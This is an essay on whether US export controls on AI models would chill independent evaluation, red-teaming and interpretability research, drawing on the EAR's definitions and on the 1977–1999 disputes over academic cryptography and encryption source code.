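# Would Export Controls on AI Models Chill Independent Evaluation and Interpretability Research?

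## What export controls regulate and what outside AI researchers need

Export controls are laws that require government permission before specified goods, software or technical information are sent abroad or shared with foreigners. Emailing a design can therefore require a license, just as shipping machine parts can. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the US Commerce Department directed the AI developer Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was already on general release, while access to Mythos 5 was more restricted. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users of both models.

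University groups, nonprofits, government institutes and freelance security researchers study commercial AI models that rival companies and hostile governments also use. Some measure what a model can do (independent evaluation). Others deliberately try to make it or its safeguards fail (red-teaming), or examine what happens inside it when it produces an output (interpretability research). Whether export controls on models would chill that work depends on what the law counts as an export and how much access the researchers had before any controls took effect.

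### How the American rules work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern American exports of civilian items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations. An exporter must answer several questions in order.

The EAR apply to "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. Technology is roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a thing. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, makes every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. A model's weights are the learned numbers that, together with its architecture, make up the working system. If an American developer gives a copy of unpublished weights to a laboratory in London, the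 copy remains subject to the EAR, and sending it on to Toronto is a "reexport".

Next the exporter classifies the item. BIS's Commerce Control List has ten categories, each divided into the same five groups, and every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In January 2025 BIS created an ECCN for certain model weights, 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. That number no longer exists. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since November 19, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule that had introduced it, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists 4E091 among the deletions. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99. Unpublished weights are presumably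 EAR99 now, unless another entry describes them.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. For a listed item, the exporter checks the reason for control against a country chart that shows which destinations require a license. Most exports of unlisted items, which are classified as EAR99, don't need one. But separate rules about the end use or the recipient can require a license for almost any item, listed or not. An exporter who needs permission first looks for an applicable License Exception, which BIS defines as a standing authorization with stated conditions. If there is none, the exporter applies for a license.

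The most important question for researchers is what counts as an export. Shipping or transmitting an item out of the country does. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its staff, includes video sessions and downloads from the cloud among its everyday examples. Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, or any organization not set up under US law. A doctoral student in Boston on a student visa is therefore a foreign person, whatever country they come from.

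The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, includes the concept of deemed exports in its definition of "export", which is reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 4801. Definitions*. This gives deemed exports a stronger legal basis than Harvard Law Review suggests when it describes Congress as having accepted them through acquiescence.

Much of the argument over AI depends on the narrower term "release." BIS defines it as inspection by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code, or an oral or written exchange of either. Sharing a password also counts if it gives someone access to controlled technology. For deemed exports, the rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

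For years, BIS's position on hosted software suggested that a person who sends a prompt to a model and reads the answer does not receive a release. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Letting people abroad use software on an American server was not an export as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. The November 2026 rule narrows this position for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, but it does so by controlling the chips and does not change the status of a prompt.

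A Harvard Law Review essay argues that hosted use of a model falls outside "release" because the user never sees weights, architecture or source code. The government would probably answer that users can still distill the model by training a second model on its outputs. That worry has substance, since Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of extracting capabilities this way. The essay replies that people can also reverse-engineer object code, yet the deemed-export rule exempts it. I would not put much weight on how similar the two kinds of extraction are, but the reply shows that the mere possibility of extraction has not been enough to trigger the rule before. A distillation theory would also cause problems for evaluators, because a large benchmark run, with thousands of systematic queries and a stored copy of every answer, looks a lot like distillation to the provider.

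Penalties for export violations are heavy enough to make people careful. Compute Law Blog puts the maximum civil penalty at $374,474 per violation. Under the 2018 act, the maximum is twice the value of the transaction if that is greater, and BIS can also bar a violator from exporting. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil liability does not require willfulness, so an honest mistake can also lead to a large fine. With a hosted model, the developer is normally the exporter and carries this risk, while the researcher faces only a loss of access. Researchers become exporters themselves when they pass controlled weights, code or technical information to a foreign colleague.

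BIS usually changes the rules by publishing them in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It can bypass this process by sending an "is informed" letter to one company, which then needs a license for the transactions the letter describes. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, and does not make them public. Broader public restrictions often follow these letters.

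Like these letters, BIS rules can take effect quickly and without prior public consultation. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) relies on a section of the 2018 act that allows final rules without prior notice and comment, and the November chip rule took effect on the day it was published, with comments open afterwards. But anyone can read a published rule, whereas an outside evaluator does not receive the letter and has to learn its terms from the company, a leak or a lawsuit.

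### What the law leaves free

Two exclusions protect most academic publishing. Their wording, quoted below, was current in August 2026. BIS amended Part 734 again in November, but its summary of the amendment mentions no change to either exclusion.

The publication exclusion, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, removes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website or distributing it without limits at a conference open to the interested public is enough. Sending a manuscript to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers also qualifies, provided the author intends the material to become public if the journal accepts it. Certain encryption software and computer files for making firearms remain controlled even after publication.

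This exclusion covers an interpretability paper posted online with its code. If a researcher instead sends unpublished code to one colleague abroad under a confidentiality agreement, the exclusion doesn't apply, although the transfer may still need no export license. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are normally covered, but model terms that forbid passing the weights on could make that uncertain. According to the Harvard Law Review, section 734.7 might plausibly cover a widely available hosted model as well. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because customers of a hosted model receive its answers, not the software.

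Section 734.8, the fundamental research exclusion, covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that the researchers must be free to publish the work, but a journal need not accept it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's guidance, *fundamental research exclusion exemption*, warns that a project loses the exclusion if its researchers accept publication restrictions or limits on the citizenship of team members.

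If a university team tests several models' safeguards and is free to publish everything it finds, its results fall within the exclusion. They fall outside it for as long as a contract lets a developer veto the paper. A research sponsor's review of a draft doesn't affect the exclusion if its sole purpose is to catch proprietary information that the sponsor supplied. Voluntary review by the US government is also compatible with the exclusion, if the researchers release the work consistently with that review.

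Under a note to section 734.8, the exclusion does not apply to controlled technology that someone releases to researchers so that they can do the research. A team could therefore be free to publish its findings about a model and still need a license, or need the developer to get one, before a foreign member could hold the weights.

### Levels of access

How much that matters depends on the kind of study. Outside researchers work at roughly five levels.

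| Access | What the researcher receives | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted prompts | Outputs, sometimes with the probability of each word | Capability tests, red-teaming, studies of behavior |
| Hosted model with reduced safeguards | Outputs with fewer refusals or filters | Estimates of what a successful bypass would expose |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Use of a further-trained copy that the provider keeps | Tests of whether training removes safeguards or draws out hidden abilities |
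| Returned activations | Internal numbers that the model computes for chosen inputs | Searches for what the model represents, and some experiments on its internal states |
| Full weights | The model itself | All of these, plus attacks that use the model's gradients, detailed tracing of its mechanisms, and exact replication later |

The last two levels are white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need this access because those who can see only outputs cannot run the strongest attacks or examine the mechanism behind a behavior. It also argues that auditors should have documentation and information about training, which they cannot get by prompting the model. Still, much useful work needs only the first level. For example, a researcher with an ordinary account can discover a safeguard bypass, a way of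 getting a model to do what its safeguards should block.

Legal exposure rises along much the same scale. The argument that no "release" occurs is strongest for prompting a hosted model and weakest for transferring unpublished weights. Fine-tuning a hosted model resembles prompting because the provider keeps the altered weights. Activations are harder to classify because, although they are not weights, a large enough collection arguably reveals something about how the model works, and BIS's definition of "release" depends on what an inspection reveals.

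### Access without any export control

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and already decides who gets past the first level. This practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it early with chosen partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, describes today's arrangements as fragmented and ad hoc. OpenAI and Anthropic run separate programs for cybersecurity work. Some security researchers complain that they don't understand what type of access they have or how much red-teaming they are allowed to do.

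There is also no agreed standard for evaluators' access. The European Union's Code of Practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define it. The EU's AI Office has statutory powers to evaluate general-purpose models and bring in independent experts, but RUSI reports that laboratories are reluctant to be open with it because it is a regulator. A US executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary arrangement for the US government to preview models above a classified threshold before any other partner. RUSI argues against the drift of access decisions into national security policy but accepts that there are reasonable grounds for tiers of access, such as vetting experts and controlling the environment in which they work.

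Companies' terms of use also constrain outside researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the rules and enforcement methods companies used against misuse also discouraged good-faith safety testing. Some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. The paper proposed that companies promise not to punish such work. It criticized researcher access programs as a poor substitute, partly because the companies choose who takes part. The findings describe company policies at the time, but they show that AI researchers feared legal trouble before there was any export order on a model.

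### Recognizing a chilling effect

A chilling effect, in the sense that matters here, is lawful and useful work that people abandon, delay, move or keep quiet because of legal risk. Five signs of it are observable, some much more easily than others:

- Withdrawal: a researcher drops a project, or a developer closes an access program to outsiders.
- Silence: the work continues, but the paper, the code or the report of a flaw stays private. This usually leaves no record unless someone later talks about it.
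- Delay: a test or publication waits for a lawyer, a license or an official clearance. Dates make this the easiest sign to measure.
- Relocation: the researcher moves to another country, or the research moves to a model that the control does not cover.
- Exclusion by nationality: a team leaves out foreign members, or a developer asks for proof of citizenship before granting access.

A deemed-export rule may require developers to exclude some researchers by nationality. A developer that refuses controlled weights to an unlicensed foreign researcher is obeying the law, and the loss to research is a direct effect of the control. If the developer turns away every foreign applicant, including those who need no license, because checking each case is too much trouble, that is a chilling effect. An assessment of the policy should include both. A license exception could reduce the direct loss, while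 clearer guidance might be enough to correct the overcaution.

The effect of an export control should be measured against the access researchers would have had without it. Comparing it with perfect access would exaggerate the harm of almost any rule, because hardly anyone outside the developers holds the weights of a leading closed model. An interpretability researcher who had no prospect of getting those weights loses nothing when a license requirement covers them. But if a control cuts off an evaluator's account halfway through a series of hosted tests, the evaluator loses access they already had, and that loss can be measured in days.

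Comparing access before and after an order also cannot by itself isolate the order's effect, because the developer might already have been about to widen access, or to withdraw the model for its own commercial or safety reasons. A new control can also make existing contracts more restrictive. If an evaluator accepted a publication veto in exchange for early access, the veto may have had no export consequences while the model needed no license. Once a control covers the technology in the evaluator's results, the same veto takes those results outside the fundamental research exclusion, and the evaluator may need a license to discuss them with a foreign colleague.

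## The NSA and academic cryptographers, 1977 to 1985

In the early 1970s, the government did most of the work in the United States on cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, worked on codes in secret. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the military counterpart of the EAR, treated cipher equipment as a munition, so anyone who exported it, or unpublished technical data about it, needed a State Department license.

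Then university researchers began to invent strong codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could tap. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that the NSA had regarded their technique as classified, though it conceded in an internal history that the two men had used no classified material.

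### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to include more of them in a symposium. Meyer said that the ITAR covered encryption, listed the journal issues that worried him, and warned that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution. He gave only his home address, but reporters at the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative, according to Wallerstein's history for the National Academies, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

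A private letter cannot create a license requirement, but the recipients of this one had no reliable way to find out how the government interpreted its own rules. Hellman had already asked NSA staff which research areas to avoid, and they had refused to tell him. He took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who advised him that publishing cryptography research would not in itself break federal law. Schwartz thought prosecutors might argue that a talk was an export of arms, though it was unclear whether that argument would survive a First Amendment challenge. Hellman remembered Schwartz promising that Stanford would defend him but adding that "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you".

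Schwartz gave this opinion three days before the symposium. He also recommended that Hellman present the papers of his graduate students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. The university would find it harder to justify paying the students' legal bills because they weren't its employees, and a long court case would do more damage to someone starting a career. The students first wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On October 10, 1977, they stood on the stage at Cornell University while Hellman spoke for them. The audience heard the research in full and on schedule, but the two students lost the chance to present their own work. The harm was small, but it is unusually well documented.

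Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had devised RSA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is a cipher that lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can read it. *Scientific American* described the scheme in August 1977, and the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who mailed MIT a stamped envelope. They received 7,000 requests, according to *Stanford Magazine*. In some retellings, MIT delayed the mailing while its lawyers considered Meyer's letter. If so, readers had to wait for the details of a method whose outline the magazine had already published. The story is plausible, but without firm dates it is weaker evidence than the arrangements at Cornell.

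MIT also kept the NSA informed without asking its permission. By 1980, Wallerstein reports, MIT routinely sent its cryptography results to the agency at the same time as to other experts for comment.

### Secrecy orders and the Justice Department's opinion

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, was restricted under a different law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. On April 21, 1978, he received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. If he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents, he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The Patent Office did not tell him why the order was issued, how long it would last, or how he could appeal.

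Davida could hardly comply with the order. He told a House subcommittee in 1980 that his department might already have sent the technical report to anyone who asked for it, and that some of the material was in a grant proposal. The order also required him to name the people who had received the report, which meant drawing colleagues into the case. After protests and national press coverage, the government withdrew the order in mid-June, about eight weeks after it arrived. Three engineers in Seattle, who had designed an inexpensive voice scrambler, received a similar order, which the government did not lift until October.

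Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, since the material had already been published. He defended the order on the scrambler. His own reviewers had disagreed about the device, and he had personally approved the request because, he told *Science*, "we should err on the side of national security". Inman also said that Davida would not have faced a secrecy order if he had simply published in a journal. He was right about patent law, but a researcher who had just read Meyer's letter might not have been reassured.

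Three weeks after Davida's order, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its legal advice, found the ITAR licensing scheme unconstitutional as applied to cryptographic ideas. The finding would have helped the cryptographers if they had known about it. In *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, a memorandum of May 11, 1978, for the president's science adviser, the office objected that the license requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak, and that it lacked meaningful safeguards. The office thought a requirement to submit cryptographic papers before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural protections.

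In a later memorandum, the Office of Legal Counsel described the opinion as dealing with information that private-sector scientists had developed "independent of government supervision or support". Much university research, including Rivest's, was federally funded, so its position was less certain. Inman disagreed with the opinion and did not regard it as binding on the NSA. The administration kept the opinion from the public until a House subcommittee released it in 1980. For about two years, researchers weighed the risk of prosecution without knowing that the government's own lawyers doubted the rule.

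In February 1980 the State Department tried to clarify the rules, stating that publishing in the United States needed no approval and that the ITAR did not cover basic theoretical research. But it still counted algorithms with an "advanced cryptologic application" as technical data, and disclosing technical data to foreigners at a conference required permission. Someone in Hellman's position would therefore have faced less legal risk publishing a paper than presenting it at a conference. By that September the department had issued no licenses that year for cryptographic technical data. Researchers may have seen no need to apply, or they may have avoided anything that might require a license.

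### What the NSA feared

Inman had become director on the day Meyer wrote his letter. In January 1979 he gave an unusual public speech in which he warned that spreading cryptologic information without controls posed "serious dangers to our broad national interests". The NSA could read some foreign codes. If American academics independently found and published the weaknesses that made this possible, foreign governments would learn they needed better codes. Academics might also discover the principles behind the American government's own equipment and so help others attack it.

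This second danger was serious partly because governments keep cipher machines for decades, so a paper on the newest designs could shorten the working life of much older machines still in use. Wallerstein notes that some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing systems to last through 2030.

Inman could not give the public examples, but he told the House subcommittee that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country had lost vital information because of publication. Researchers had no way to check this. Still, he said that any restriction on publishing within the United States should apply only to a central core of information, with the burden of proof on the government, review by a court, and compensation for people who lost money.

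Hellman answered that secrecy carried a security risk too. Businesses were starting to store and send valuable information by computer, and he told Schwartz that inadequate commercial cryptography "poses an internal national security threat". Inman visited researchers in California and came away understanding the commercial need, though he still worried about sales abroad. Decades later he told Stanford Magazine that foreign users had taken up the new methods much more slowly than he had expected: "You had a supply but no demand for it." By then he was as concerned about weak commercial security as Hellman had been. The damage was slower and smaller than the NSA had predicted, though this doesn't show that the original fear was unreasonable.

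### Voluntary review

An internal panel gave Inman a choice between doing nothing, seeking a new law and persuading researchers to cooperate. He sought a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, but the proposal made no progress in Congress, which left him with persuasion.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. None of them obtained a security clearance for the work, so they had to assume that some publications could endanger national security. They rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

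Under the plan they recommended in 1981, the NSA would consult technical societies about which subjects to cover, then invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to journals. Its reviewers would return each paper promptly and explain any changes, deletions or delays they wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who objected could go to a five-member committee. The NSA director would choose two of its members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three. Neither the author nor the journal would have to accept the committee's advice.

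Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that cryptographers could not separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the procedure and raised security concerns about two. The authors and the agency settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction, though Wallerstein does not say what the authors changed. Two objections in about 46 papers is a low rate, and 46 papers was a substantial share of a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The figures can't show how long authors waited, or whether anyone decided against writing a paper because the NSA would read it.

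The NSA was not fully satisfied either. It disliked reviewing papers that journals were already considering, and it worried that an author might publish a "blockbuster" before anyone could object. The system lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it ended when the growing number of uses for cryptography overwhelmed it.

Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and an agency with the expertise to judge their papers. AI evaluation is a much larger field, so a similar scheme would need far more reviewers.

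### What stopped and what waited

The NSA had more influence through research funding than through the threat of prosecution. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much of the academic work, had agreed in 1977 to show cryptography proposals to the NSA, but it would not accept a recommendation to reject a proposal unless the NSA gave reasons. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA judged that publishing the likely results would harm national security, and it offered to discuss NSA funding for the work.

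On August 14 an NSF official told Adleman that the foundation would not pay for parts of his project. Adleman did not want NSA money, because he feared the agency would classify his results. The NSF approved his proposal on December 9, on the new condition that he report any potentially classifiable results and hold back publication for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant, and Rivest did not receive his award until September 25, 1981. The dispute probably accounts for only part of this apparent delay of more than a year, because Rivest had applied a year early by mistake.

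These are the clearest delays in the cryptography record, along with the eight weeks of Davida's secrecy order and the longer wait in Seattle. None of them came from an export license. Meyer's letter, which invoked export law, changed who spoke at Cornell, but the papers were still presented.

There is also some evidence that the NSA kept research out of print. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who helped found the journal *Cryptologia*, wrote to the House subcommittee in March 1980 about three such articles. A Bell Labs researcher had withdrawn an accepted paper on breaking an obsolete cipher machine, apparently after NSA staff visited him. Pressure on managers at Sandia Laboratories had ended plans to submit another. The third was Deavours's own 100-page paper on how Polish mathematicians broke the German Enigma cipher before the Second World War. He sent it to the NSA and asked for a reply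 within about two weeks. About three months later, an official called and asked him not to publish. Deavours was willing to agree, but said he had "wanted a decent reason".

Only the last of these accounts is first-hand, and it describes a request from the agency, with no license or prosecution involved. Senate investigators looked into another claim, that NSA pressure had led a university to remove published material from its library, and found that it had not happened. But they concluded that vague rules created uncertainty that was bad for creative research.

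Wallerstein does not report any cryptographer leaving the country or the field over the dispute. Researchers were moving into cryptography, which is evidence against a broad chilling effect, although growing commercial demand could have hidden a smaller one.

### From conferences to Directive 189

Exclusion by nationality is easier to document outside cryptography. In February 1980 the Commerce Department used the EAR to make the American Vacuum Society withdraw invitations to Soviet and East European scientists for a California conference on bubble memories, a type of computer storage. Chinese scientists were already on their way, and officials let them attend under conditions. Every foreign participant had to promise not to pass unpublished information to anyone from the Eastern bloc.

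Physics Today reported that the government later used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences with foreigners present. Several scientific societies protested, while a few began to censor themselves. This self-censorship was a chilling effect in the strict sense, because the societies added restrictions of their own after the government had directly blocked some papers.

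On September 21, 1985, President Reagan responded with *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, known as National Security Decision Directive 189. His administration's policy was that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research, agencies were to classify it. Fundamental research meant basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development.

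The White House relied partly on a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, which found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a significant amount of American technology but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss. But the directive warned that closer ties between government, universities and industry might make the problem worse.

Choosing classification over export control meant that researchers would learn about a restriction earlier. Before awarding a grant, an agency had to consider whether to classify the project, so a scientist could turn down secret work at the start. Under export rules, a scientist might finish an unclassified project and then discover that presenting it to a foreign audience required a license.

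The directive's protection applied only to federally funded work and left room for restrictions under existing statutes, including export-control laws. Agencies could also review research in progress and classify it later. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described academics' relief at the directive but warned of a loophole. The fundamental research exclusion in today's EAR grew out of this policy and does not depend on federal funding. For cryptographers, though, the directive did not settle how research in the form of working software would be treated. Publishing encryption code online could still require an arms-export license, a requirement that led to litigation in the 1990s.

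## Publishing encryption source code: the Karn, Bernstein and Junger cases

By the early 1990s a cryptographer could post a working cipher on the internet in a few minutes, and readers in any country could copy it. The State Department treated this as an arms export. The US Munitions List, which set out what the ITAR controlled, included software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", as quoted by the trial court in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of State*. The list made exceptions for cash machines and some mass-market products.

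The government still feared, as Inman had, that better codes abroad would deprive it of intelligence. In a statement quoted in Fletcher's 1999 appeals opinion, *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, William Lowell, who headed the State Department's arms-export office, said that terrorists and drug smugglers, as well as foreign armies, could use encryption to hide their messages.

*Preliminary Injunction*, a draft order that lawyers for the law professor Peter Junger wrote in 1996, describes the process for a researcher who wanted to post code. The researcher first asked Lowell's office for a "commodity jurisdiction" ruling on whether the code was a munition. If it was, the researcher had to register with the office for at least $250, even without any connection to the arms trade, and then apply for a license. The draft order also says the rules required exporters to identify each foreign recipient, which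 nobody posting a file on an open website could do.

At the end of 1996 the government moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department and the EAR, but posting encryption code online still required a license. For encryption software alone, "export" now included putting it on any site that people abroad could reach, unless the poster took adequate precautions to keep them out. As Fletcher noted, encryption software also lost the exclusions for published material and fundamental research. Printed source code stayed exempt, though Commerce reserved the right to control listings that a machine could easily scan.

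### PGP on the internet and on paper

Philip Zimmermann, a software developer, released a free email-encryption program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") inside the United States in June 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The US Customs Service suspected him of breaking the ITAR and investigated him for three years. In his sworn *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he says customs officers detained him at Dulles airport in November 1994 and questioned him without a lawyer, although he repeatedly asked for one. The investigation ended in January 1996 without an indictment, so no court decided whether he had exported anything.

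While the investigation was still open, MIT Press prepared to publish PGP's source code as a book. The book contained everything needed for a full version of the program, in a typeface that a scanner could read. The editor, Robert Prior, sent proofs to the State Department on January 24, 1995, with a letter explaining why the press believed the ITAR did not apply. According to the *Declaration of Robert V. Prior*, he called every week or two and in April asked for faster handling, but had no answer by the planned publication date in May.

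On June 6 the press shipped the book anyway, to its British warehouse and to shops in Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan. That day a State Department official told Prior that Commerce had no objection but that the NSA wanted the book controlled. The official would not put the NSA's view in writing. MIT Press never received a ruling, nobody tried to stop the sales, and the book sold out two printings.

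So MIT Press openly sold abroad, on paper, a later version of the program whose electronic spread had made its author a criminal suspect. The press lost at most a few weeks, but it could go ahead only because a large institution was willing to act without an answer. In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, an employee of PGP's company recalls that after export agents asked about a source-code book that had gone abroad, a manager told the developers to take their computers home every night in case the FBI raided the office. Two weeks later, an agent called to say that selling a book was legal after all.

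### Karn's diskette

Philip Karn, a Qualcomm network engineer acting on his own behalf, set out to test whether export rules treated source code on disk differently from the same code in print. On February 12, 1994, he asked the State Department whether Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several strong ciphers, needed an export license. On March 2 the department said no. A week later he asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department decided that the diskette was a "defense article".

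The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that helped Karn, noted that the department had far exceeded its limit of 15 working days for the diskette request. The appeals took longer. Richey's 1996 opinion in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* records that Karn's first appeal took about four months and his second just over six. Each should have taken 30 days, according to Karn's *The Applied Cryptography Case - Detailed History*. The final refusal came on June 13, 1995, a week after MIT Press had shipped the PGP book.

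The government defended the distinction by arguing that code on a disk was easier to put to use. In its *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, it said Karn had conceded that his code was only a few steps from an operating encryption program. A printed listing required more work and gave more room for error. This argument had some force if the aim was to slow everyday use of encryption, since few people will type out a cipher by hand. It had much less force if the aim was to keep the code from a foreign government, which could easily have someone type it in. Karn (2000), in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, added that the code had been on foreign websites for years.

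Judge Charles Richey ruled against Karn on March 22, 1996. Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items the government put on the munitions list, and Richey read that bar as also applying to the decision that the list covered Karn's diskette. Karn could still bring constitutional claims, but he lost those too. Richey held that the rule was content-neutral, meaning that it did not depend on the ideas the code expressed, so it had to pass only the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. That test allows an incidental restriction on expression if the restriction serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and goes no further than necessary.

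The appeals court never decided whether Richey was right. The move to the Commerce Department took effect days before the hearing in January 1997, and the judges sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new rules. Commerce also refused to allow the diskette's export. A new trial judge granted Karn a hearing on the evidence in February 1999, but in January 2000 the government allowed the export of most publicly available encryption source code, and Karn agreed to a dismissal. For almost six years he could not lawfully send abroad on disk the same code he could have mailed as a book. His diskette contained no new research, so the case is better evidence of how officials applied the rule than of what scientists lost.

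### Bernstein's Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein had new work of his own to publish. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, a method of turning a hash function into a cipher. A hash function condenses a message into a short code, and a good one is very hard to reverse. The ITAR controlled ciphers but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd, and he wrote Snuffle partly to show how easily someone could turn a hash function into a cipher. The program was less than four printed pages long and could not encrypt anything until the user added a hash function.

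Bernstein wanted to publish a paper and the source code for Snuffle, and to discuss them with other cryptographers. His *Documents in chronological order* dates his first request to the State Department to June 30, 1992. The department ruled that Snuffle was a munition and required a license for the code, a set of instructions in English, and the paper. Bernstein spent much of 1993 writing letters to find out what he could do, and sued in February 1995. That June the department said that it did not control the paper. According to EFF, which backed the lawsuit, the department had by then held back an ordinary academic paper for more than two years. Bernstein's lawyers gave the court Justice Department memos from 1984 that repeated the constitutional doubts of 1978.

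The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, sided with Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, she found that the ITAR's licensing scheme for encryption was an unlawful prior restraint, and in August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the new Commerce rules. She ordered the government not to enforce those rules against him, then narrowed the order to let him post only Snuffle and its updates during the government's appeal. The appeals court suspended the narrowed order on September 22, 1997, so he had permission to post his program for less than a month.

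### The test for a license to publish

On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, voted two to one to uphold Patel's decision. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first had to decide whether Bernstein could challenge the licensing scheme as a whole without applying for a license. He could if the scheme gave officials wide discretion and was closely enough connected to expression.

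The government did not seriously dispute that cryptographers used source code to communicate. It argued that code differed from a recipe or a blueprint because it could make a computer work without informing anyone of anything. It said it was regulating that function, whatever ideas the code contained. Fletcher replied that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it. More importantly, she saw no reason why expression should lose its protection because it also had a useful function. She compared cryptographers' use of code with mathematicians' use of equations.

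Fletcher then applied a test from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, along with later rulings against giving officials unlimited discretion.

| Safeguard | What the encryption rules offered |
|---|---|
| Standards that limit the official's discretion | Officials asked only whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests |
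| A decision within a short, fixed time | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred the case to the president, and none on internal appeals |
| Prompt review by a court | None |
| The government must go to court and prove its case | The applicant had to seek permission; Fletcher did not decide whether this safeguard was necessary |

The scheme failed on the first three. The Supreme Court also allows a prior restraint when publication would directly and immediately endanger the country, but the government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would do so. Because the ruling rested largely on procedure, Commerce might have been able to keep a license requirement for source code by adding clear criteria, deadlines and access to a judge. The majority emphasized that it was not treating all software as expressive, and it expressed no view on object code. Its application to model weights would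 therefore have been unclear even if the decision had remained in force.

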